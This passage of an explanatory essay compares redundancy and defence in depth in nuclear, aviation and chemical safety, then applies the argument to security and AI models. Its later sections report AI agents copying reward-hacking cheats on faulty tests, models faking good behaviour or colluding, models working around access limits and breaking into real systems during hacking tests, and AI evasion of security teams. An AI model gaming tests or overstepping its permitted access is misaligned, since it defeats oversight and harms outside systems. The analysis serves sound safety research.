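| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | No |

In the top row, about one aircraft in 100 is flying without its backup. In the bottom row hardly any are, but an aircraft with the hidden failure would crash after about 1,000 hours on average. The rule excludes both cases by limiting the chance that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000 and the rate of the second failure to about once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer must also show that adding another protection would be impractical.

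Suppose a lock can fail unnoticed about once in 100,000 hours. If mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed stays below 1 in 1,000. If they check it only every 1,000 hours, the chance can rise to 1 in 100, and the design no longer complies. The safety case therefore depends on the inspections, and the rule makes them mandatory. The FAA gives the example of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 after a badly lubricated part of its tail controls wore out. All 88 people on board died.

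Nobody can yet judge the rule by its effect on accidents, because it covers only new designs and most of it was already normal practice. Europe's regulator had adopted similar limits on hidden failures in January 2020.

### Chemical plants and the counting of layers

Chemical engineers often check their defences with layer-of-protection analysis, a simple calculation that became common in the 1990s. They estimate how often one possible cause of an accident occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each protection fails to stop the accident.

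Suppose a controller fails about once in ten years and lets the pressure in a tank rise. An alarm should alert the operator, who fails to prevent the accident one time in ten. If that happens, an interlock should shut off the supply, and it fails one time in 100. Finally, a relief valve should release the pressure, and it also fails one time in 100. The tank then bursts with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

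or once in a million years. Nobody could measure such a rate, but engineers can check the figures that go into it. To support the 0.01 for the interlock, for example, they would need about 300 tests of similar interlocks without a failure.

The multiplication is valid only if the protections are independent, so engineers may count a protection only if it shares nothing important with the others or with the event that started the trouble. If the alarm and the interlock use the same pressure sensor, engineers may count only one of them.

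| What uses the shared sensor | Protections that count | Tank bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is shared | Alarm, interlock, relief valve | Once in 1 million years |
| Alarm and interlock | Interlock, relief valve | Once in 100,000 years |
| Alarm, interlock and the controller that failed | Relief valve | Once in 1,000 years |

The last row covers the case where the controller failed because the sensor did. The alarm and interlock would receive the same false reading, so neither would act.

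Counting only the interlock gives a safe upper limit on the frequency, however much the alarm and the interlock have in common, because the two can't both fail more often than the interlock does. The true frequency can be lower, since the alarm still helps when something other than the sensor has failed. If the sensor causes half of the interlock's failures, the true frequency is about 5.5 in a million years, between the first two results in the table. Like the FAA's requirement about single failures, this rule means engineers don't have to estimate how often protections fail together.

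The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 shows how protections that share a sensor can fail together. A gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling, and the control room alarms stayed silent because they relied on the same gauge. A separate switch should have cut off the supply, but it had a hidden fault because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold it in its working position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people.

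Layer-of-protection analysis has other weaknesses. Its figures are often industry averages rounded to the nearest power of ten, and each result covers only one starting event. If ten different events could each burst the tank once in a million years, the tank will burst about once in 100,000 years, and any event the engineers have missed makes a burst more likely.

Estimates of human error are among the more doubtful figures. Chemical engineers commonly assume that an operator will miss one alarm in ten, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of flight crew errors. It asks specialists to judge whether a crew could notice the problem and respond in time. If not, it expects a change to the design or the task.

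### What the three industries have in common

| | Nuclear power | Airliners | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Good for pumps and valves, poor for extreme natural events | Very good, from tens of millions of flights a year | Good for standard parts, poorer for unusual processes |
| Stability of design | Designs change slowly, but each site has its own hazards | New models closely resemble old ones | Plants differ, but use many of the same parts |
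| Safe state | Partial, since a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown | None until the aircraft has landed | Often available, except where a reaction can run out of control |
| Independence rules | Each level should have independent protections | Failures count as one unless shown to be independent | Only independent protections count |
| Outside inspection | A national regulator licenses and inspects each plant | A regulator approves each design before use | Varies by country, with much left to the company |

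A safe state is useful but not essential, since airliners have a good safety record without one in flight. Downer's account of that record suggests that failure data and stable designs matter more. Chemical plants vary more than airliners, but their ordinary valves and sensors fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Fukushima's designers lacked comparable data on extreme earthquakes and tsunamis. The IAEA says they relied mainly on historical records, which cover too short a period to reveal the largest ones.

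Good data on individual parts are of little use without a strict rule for deciding whether the parts fail independently. Engineers at Fukushima could have known the failure rate of every diesel generator and still not anticipated losing nearly all of them within minutes. Aviation and the chemical industry take the safer approach of treating protections as dependent until someone shows otherwise.

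Companies also have a financial reason to conclude that their protections are independent, because adding more costs money. An outside inspector can challenge that conclusion, but only with enough authority. According to the IAEA, several organisations shared responsibility for nuclear safety in Japan before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, and it was not fully clear which could issue binding instructions. No regulation required owners to reassess natural hazards during a plant's lifetime, and people in the industry tended not to question whether the plants were safe.

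Three industries are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially as aviation has most of them at once. The Fukushima accident provides better evidence because it allows a comparison within one plant, with the same owner and regulator. The plant withstood an unexpectedly strong earthquake because it had a large margin, then failed in a flood for which it had almost none. The FAA recommends margins to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

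### The lists they still keep

All three industries still list possible failures. The FAA expects manufacturers to first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail, then trace the causes with FMEA and fault trees. It also recommends three searches for shared causes. Engineers check each zone of the aircraft to see what lies close together, consider outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for design or maintenance errors that could affect several parts at once.

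Modern microchips are too complicated for engineers to list every way they could fail, so FAA guidance suggests assuming that every failure of a chip has the effect under study. The NASA manual makes the same assumption about the rarer failures of an amplifier.

The nuclear industry uses lists of possible threats even for defence in depth. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) lists what could threaten each safety function, and how, so that engineers can check whether all five levels of defence provide for it. Chemical engineers usually get the starting events for their calculations from a hazard and operability study. A team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction.

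These lists also help protect against failures that are not on them. An engineer who knows that two protections share a sensor, a basement or a power supply can separate them, which makes it less likely that a single unlisted cause will disable both.

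## What changes when an intelligent attacker causes the failure

Engineers look for shared sensors, basements and power supplies so that one accident cannot disable several protections at once. An attacker may look for the same things to disable them. *Reliability and Security* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports security researcher Crispin Cowan's view that redundancy can deal with random faults but security flaws need different protection.

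### Chance and deliberate search

Suppose three protections all fail on the same one input in a billion, and the system receives a million inputs a day. If the inputs come randomly from ordinary use, the protections fail together about once in 1,000 days. If designers reduce the shared failures to one input in a trillion, the average wait rises to about 2,700 years. But in both cases, an attacker who knows an input that defeats all three protections gets through on the first attempt and can use it again the next day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) contrasts a program that recommends products, whose users dismiss its mistakes, with a defence, whose opponents search for its mistakes and reuse them.

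A smaller gap slows down an attacker who has to guess blindly. Capable attackers rarely have to, because they can study a copy of the product or learn from its responses, so even a small gap may be enough for them.

This weakens premise 3 most. A measured failure rate holds only for one operational profile, and an attacker can choose a situation that almost never arises in ordinary use. By the rule of three, three billion random tests without a failure would show that probably fewer than one input in a billion causes a failure, but not that no input does. Security testers therefore imitate attackers. It is useful to know that a skilled team found no way in after two weeks, but that doesn't give a failure rate, and a better team may still find one.

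Redundancy has a similar problem. Lamport and colleagues' method for coping with treacherous parts works when an attacker controls some of the computers, but only up to a fixed number. If all the computers run the same program, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to control them all.

Physical limits hold up better against an attacker. The Therac-20's interlocks would have stopped the beam even if somebody had altered the software on purpose, as long as that person could not also reach the interlocks.

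*Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends a probabilistic approach to security and shows that some insights from reliability also apply there. A defender doesn't know which gaps exist or who is looking for them, so some use of probability seems unavoidable. However, the chance of a break-in is much less stable than the chance of a valve failing, because it can jump overnight when news of a flaw spreads.

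### The combination lock

A combination lock has three wheels with 100 positions each. If it responds only when all three are right, a thief may need 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tries. If each wheel clicks at its correct position, the thief can solve the wheels one at a time, in at most 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries. At one try a second, the clicks cut the maximum time from more than 11 days to five minutes.

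| Wheels | Most tries, silent lock | Most tries, clicking lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

Adding a 100-number wheel to a combination lock makes it 100 times harder to open if the lock is silent, but adds only 100 tries if each wheel clicks at the right number. Similarly, attackers who can tell which layer of protection refused them can work on one layer at a time. A system should therefore give the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer was responsible. Many login pages, for example, don't reveal whether the name or the password was wrong. The layers can still record the reason in a private log for engineers, but honest users get less help correcting their mistakes.

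Limiting the number of attempts also helps. Suppose the lock stops accepting tries for an hour after every five wrong ones. A thief would then need up to about 23 years to open the silent lock and 59 hours to open the clicking one. The clicking lock is still weak, but a thief who needs all 300 tries triggers 59 lockouts. If a guard has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the chance that all 59 go unnoticed is about 1 in 500.

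This limit also lets a vandal keep the owner out by entering wrong numbers. The owner therefore needs another way to get in, just as a monitor needs a fallback when stopping is not safe. The limit does not affect a thief who has bought an identical lock and is practising on it at home.

### Many weak layers or one strong one

Suppose a system has five weak layers of protection that each stop 90% of accidental dangers. If the layers fail independently, only one danger in 100,000 gets past all five. But an attacker who needs one day to defeat each layer, and can tell when it has been defeated, gets through all five in five days. A single layer that takes a year to defeat would be much better against this attacker.

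OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that no number of consumer-grade security products would stop capable attackers, such as a state's hackers. Each layer also costs money that could have been spent on a stronger one. Adding layers creates more interactions, some of which an attacker can exploit, and makes the defence as a whole harder to understand.

Extra layers can also create false confidence, as Sagan warned in the case of nuclear guards. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a response to Sagan's paper, goes further and says that many attempts to improve safety or security weaken the system.

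A commenter on OscarD's essay replied that safety engineers do not see a choice between many leaky barriers and one sound barrier, and that they add a second because even a very good barrier is rarely perfect. OscarD answered that a limited budget does force a choice. But the essay also gives good reasons for several layers. Even a program that experts have checked thoroughly may contain a flaw nobody knows about, and a layer too weak to stop an attacker may still delay the attack, force the attacker to use more resources and alert the defenders.

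These benefits depend on somebody watching and being able to respond in time. In the example of five layers that last a day each, suppose the defenders have a 30% chance of noticing the attack on any given day. If they can stop it as soon as they notice, their chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the response takes three days, they have to notice within the first two, and the chance falls to 51%. If it takes five days, they are always too late. Cutting the response from three days to two raises the chance from 51% to 66%, as would adding a sixth layer. Defenders who already have several layers may therefore do better to spend money on responding faster.

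### Detection and response

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention where the danger is serious. He cites a saying of his former colleague Butler Lampson that alarms do more than locks to keep burglars out. Barak is writing about people who seek an AI system's help with a weapon, but much of the reasoning applies more widely. A determined attacker who meets a refusal will try another way, and if refusals are the only defence, the attacker has to succeed only once. Detection helps because every attempt is another chance to catch the attacker.

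If each attempt has only a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of setting off at least one. Here the rule of three helps the defender. But the calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of setting off the alarm. An alarm can have blind spots, just as the protections it monitors can, and an attacker who finds one can make all 300 attempts there.

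Barak also points out that defenders can make an alarm more sensitive than a lock, because a false alarm does not interrupt honest users and only takes time to investigate. But if a system handles a million honest requests a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, investigators get 1,000 false alarms a day and may overlook a real one. Barak accepts that monitoring also conflicts with privacy.

Detection helps little if the harm is immediate and irreversible. Barak still considers prevention essential, and physical security generally combines prevention with detection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* describes how American nuclear plants back up their fences with active monitoring. The plants also test their guards in mock attacks. Each plant used to hold one about every eight years, and umpires judged who had shouted "Bang!" first. After the September 2001 attacks,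 the regulator increased the frequency to about once every three years, and participants began using laser guns. Such tests measure how well fences, alarms and guards work together, which testing each one separately would not show.

### When every machine has the same flaw

Attackers can practise on their own copy of a program, and they gain more from doing so if thousands of other systems run the same program. Security researchers call widespread use of the same software a monoculture. Ghanem sums up a 2003 warning by Geer and colleagues about operating systems as "one flaw, all instances". In the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, one flaw disabled many systems by accident, but an attacker with a suitable flaw could choose when to use it.

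*Diversity against accidental and deliberate faults* proposes diversity as a defence against both design faults and intrusions. How much it helps depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an operating system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in this year. A company can put all its machines on one such system or divide them between two whose flaws are independent:

| What the attacker can enter | One system | Two systems |
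|---|---|---|
| Every machine | 10% | 1% |
| At least one machine | 10% | 19% |

Dividing the machines makes a total shutdown much less likely, which is valuable for a power grid or a hospital. But if every machine holds the same secret, an attacker needs to break into only one of them, so dividing them nearly doubles the company's risk of having the secret stolen.

Running two systems also means installing two sets of updates and employing people who understand both. If the company cannot afford this and one system falls behind on its updates, the 10% figure for that system will rise. The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, wrote that engineers "badly lack knowledge" of how much diversity improves reliability in practice.

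Buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee diversity either, because their products may contain the same components. Ghanem has a similar concern about companies that use AI both to write software and to check it. A checker trained on much the same material as the writer may miss the same flaws. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. If it misses 50% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, five times as many flaws get through as would if the two AIs' errors were independent.

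### The falling price of search

Attackers have limited time and money. If a flaw is worth $10,000 to a thief and costs $50,000 to find, it may be safe to leave it in place. If the cost of finding it falls to $500, the same flaw becomes dangerous even though the product has not changed.

AI is making such searches much cheaper for both defenders and attackers. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems worked without human help and cost an average of about $152 per task. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and repaired 11. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports a similar advantage over human searchers in the software of internet-connected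 devices.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy was a simulated company network, the hardest AISI had built. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

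| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network under these conditions. We can infer much less about other networks, because all 12 runs were on the same one.

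The conditions also favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking when the public uses the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if they were an attacker who already had a foothold, although they had no login details. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. It was also smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The institute nevertheless regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

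The experiment therefore shows that careful construction and standard defences could not stop these models from compromising the network once they had some access. It does not show whether the models could have evaded a security team, which Barak considers the most important part of the defence. A good team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, but only 5 hours and 18 minutes to notice the fastest, which could happen overnight while nobody was at work.

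There is some evidence that the models' ability to avoid detection has improved less than their other skills. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for the earlier model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The evasion score comes from set exercises, so it does not show how often a real security team would catch the model.

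Many attackers outside the laboratory do not yet need to discover new weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited new weaknesses. Organisations can close many of these gaps with ordinary measures. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised them after the Zero Energy result to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

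Defenders cannot always act as fast as attackers, because a hasty change may break a system that people depend on. An NCSC official quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Ghanem suggests letting automatic defences act only within limits set beforehand, and only when people can reverse the action, such as disconnecting a suspect computer. Installing updates within hours also leaves little time for a staged release, which could have limited the CrowdStrike crash.

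## Applying the argument to AI models

AI models are hard to predict even when nobody is attacking them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, is a program containing billions of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's answers are good enough. No programmer chooses these numbers, and engineers can't say what most of them do. FMEA starts from a list of parts and the ways each can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and engineers have no comparable list for a model.

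An AI model's inputs are open-ended too. People can ask a chatbot anything, and an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) also reads whatever pages and files it comes across. Barak writes on the blog Windows on Theory that people can't judge general AI by a single outcome, such as a safe landing, because it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

Premise 1 is therefore hardly disputed for AI models, and methods that need no complete list of failures look attractive. The other premises are harder to satisfy, because they require backups to fail independently, tests to resemble real use, and limits to cover dangers that someone can describe.

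### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Developers use several techniques to make a model behave well, in the hope that one will work where another fails. If ten techniques each fail independently with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, it is 0.1. Dung and Mai (2025) give these figures in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to show why it matters which techniques fail together. If only 5% of each technique's failures had a cause that defeated all ten, the probability of all ten failing together would be about 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200, under the beta-factor model.

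Dung and Mai chose seven techniques to represent current research:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
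- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, then uses the combined results to train a stronger model.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of AI that explains things and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

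They then considered seven conditions and judged which techniques each one might defeat.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay for a costly technique | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
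| Models collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

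Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure modes. They also take the least extra work, because developers can add them to existing training methods. Dung and Mai think this shared reliance on existing methods explains much of the overlap in failure modes. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Only the last of the seven failure modes could make both fail, although nobody had yet shown that debate works in a highly capable model.

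A developer may gain more from adding a mediocre technique of a different kind than a good one of the same kind. Suppose the present technique fails with probability 0.1. If the developer adds another that also fails with probability 0.1, but half of its failures coincide with those of the first, both fail together with probability 0.05. If the developer instead adds an independent technique that fails with probability 0.2, both fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

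The analysis rests on judgement rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. An entry in the table means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. That chance could be 1% or 90%, so readers cannot calculate from the table how often two techniques would fail together. The table also disagrees with the text in places. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, but their table shows it as safe from both. They also deliberately left out monitoring and safety tests, which may share fewer failure modes with training because they work so differently.

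### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure some of this overlap by giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% by chance).

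These chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting. Some wrong answers would mislead people too, so part of the excess agreement might appear in any group taking the test. But the pattern suggests that buying models from several suppliers may not add much diversity. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and more accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

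Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Any good recruiter would presumably have turned down some of those applicants, so shared errors do not account for the whole difference.

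For safety, the question is how much a second or third opinion is worth. Developers often use models as judges, for instance to decide which of two answers is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the value of n judges as an equivalent number of independent ones. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

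n judges count as n independent judges when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. As n grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, even a thousand judges count as fewer than two independent ones.

Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, by von Neumann's formula for three machines, but it was right 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if the errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a data set about the safety of answers, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge, at 71%.

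Other studies found similar results on different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three older models, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates.

| Who gives the answers | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
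| Ten answers from five smaller models as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three older models as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three human forecasters, at a typical correlation (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Thirty estimates from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Thirty estimates from one small model (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | about 0.9 | 1.1 |

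Asking one model the same question 30 times is thus little better than asking once, at least for these estimates. The cause is uncertain. Models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text, but errors in the answer key would also produce the correlation.

Correlations between pairs also leave out something that matters for backups, which is how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer two sets of four questions:

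| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both sets, each model is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, so the pairwise figures are identical. But in the first set at least one model is right on every question, while in the second all three fail on one question in four. A majority vote would be wrong three times in the first set and once in the second. The pairwise figures are therefore not enough to work out how often all three models fail together or how well a vote would do.

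In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. That is about 2.5 times as often as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though with only 17 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got more than 94.8% of the problems right.

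Even when one model has the right answer, a majority vote may not select it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beats the best one on tasks with checkable answers.

Diversity helps more if the models or methods really differ. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones was only 0.07. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and this mixed group did best on the safety questions. On the other questions, the three leading models did better by themselves. *Theoria* (2026) compared a structured way of checking solutions with two judges that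 assessed each solution as a whole. For each pair of methods, both failed on only 14% to 36% of the problems where at least one failed. This is promising, but only 15 problems produced any errors. Superficial differences may not be enough, since programs in three languages shared one misunderstanding about circles in the coding-agent version of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### When one agent's cheating spreads to others

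In the examples so far, the models failed in the same way without communicating. Agents that work in teams can also influence one another, so a failure may spread from one agent to the next, as disconnections spread through the Spanish grid.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test required. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

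Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' programs, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The size of the effect varied between models:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
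| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. A separate experiment traced a similar difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

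Redundancy could protect much less well if agents see one another cheat, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose three agents each cheat with probability 0.07 and a majority decides. If they act independently, the majority cheats with probability 3 × 0.07² − 2 × 0.07³, or about 1.4%. Suppose instead that whenever one agent cheats, the other two see the cheat accepted before they submit, and each copies it with probability 0.94. At least one of the three cheats first with probability 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. The majority then almost always cheats, which makes a joint failure about 14 times as likely as when the agents act independently.

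Catching the first cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had already been accepted.

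Vaid also linked 256 agents in a network where each could see the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. One agent had orders to cheat in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. By the fourth round, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks were given a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The habit did last within a single conversation, where 70% of agents shown an accepted cheat on their first problem also cheated on the next one, compared with 32% of the others.

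Agents may have copied the cheats because the label acted as permission, which would explain why changing only the label had such a large effect. They may also simply have copied what worked, since the file showed them a program that passed when no honest program could. That would explain why so many copied rejected cheats. All the problems had the same kind of fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in real work.

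The early rule for N-version programming, that teams must not consult each other, would prevent this kind of spread, but it would also remove much of the benefit of a team, whose members build on one another's work. As a compromise, Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests.

The experiments also bear on premise 3. Someone who tested these agents one at a time would have estimated that they cheat on 7% of such problems. That estimate would have been correct for single agents but badly wrong for a team, because a failure rate holds only for the conditions of the test, as with Ariane 5. For AI models, those conditions can change whenever somebody gives them a new tool, a new task or new agents to work with.

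### Cutting the internet connection

Limits on what a model can reach do not depend on knowing why it might misbehave. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In it, Anthropic described four kinds of action that its models had taken:

- They used a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server.
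- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- They used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool they had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects of the known cases minimal. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

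Anthropic's engineers could have written a rule against each of the four actions, but the next model might have done something those rules didn't cover. Without an internet connection, a model under evaluation can't submit a form on any real website, whether it has misread its instructions, mistaken a real site for a simulated one or failed in a way nobody has thought of. Premise 4 applies especially well here because the engineers only had to identify one hazard, a model acting on outside systems during a test, and didn't have to list its possible causes.

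The limit prevents evaluators from watching how a model behaves on real websites, and a simulated site may leave out whatever would have caused trouble. The limit also applies only to evaluations, although Anthropic had seen unintended actions in ordinary internal use too. Customers often use Claude because it can search the web, so applying the same limit to them would remove much of the product's value.

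The UK AI Security Institute has made a similar change. It no longer gives models internet access as standard when it tests their hacking skills. It had deliberately allowed access while testing a model called Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

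A limit is useful only if it is in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' or organisations' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Wrongly believing the limit was in force was worse than having no limit, because people relied on it and the models had instructions to attack what was supposedly a simulation.

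Finding the incidents afterwards took a great deal of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. It had missed a group of records from other tests with internet access, and one of those records contained the fourth. A wider search covered about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. A precaution that would take much less work is to try to open an outside web page from inside each test environment before the test starts, just as engineers operate a relief valve to make sure that it opens.

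### A small checker for a 17-million-line proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A day later, mathematicians had full confidence in the proof, even though it filled 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, and much of it came from an AI model whose mistakes nobody could have listed.

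They could trust the proof because Alpöge had released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly, the proof can be trusted whether its author was a careful mathematician, an unreliable AI model or somebody trying to cheat. This resembles Sha's sorting example, in which a simple check made an unverified program safe to use.

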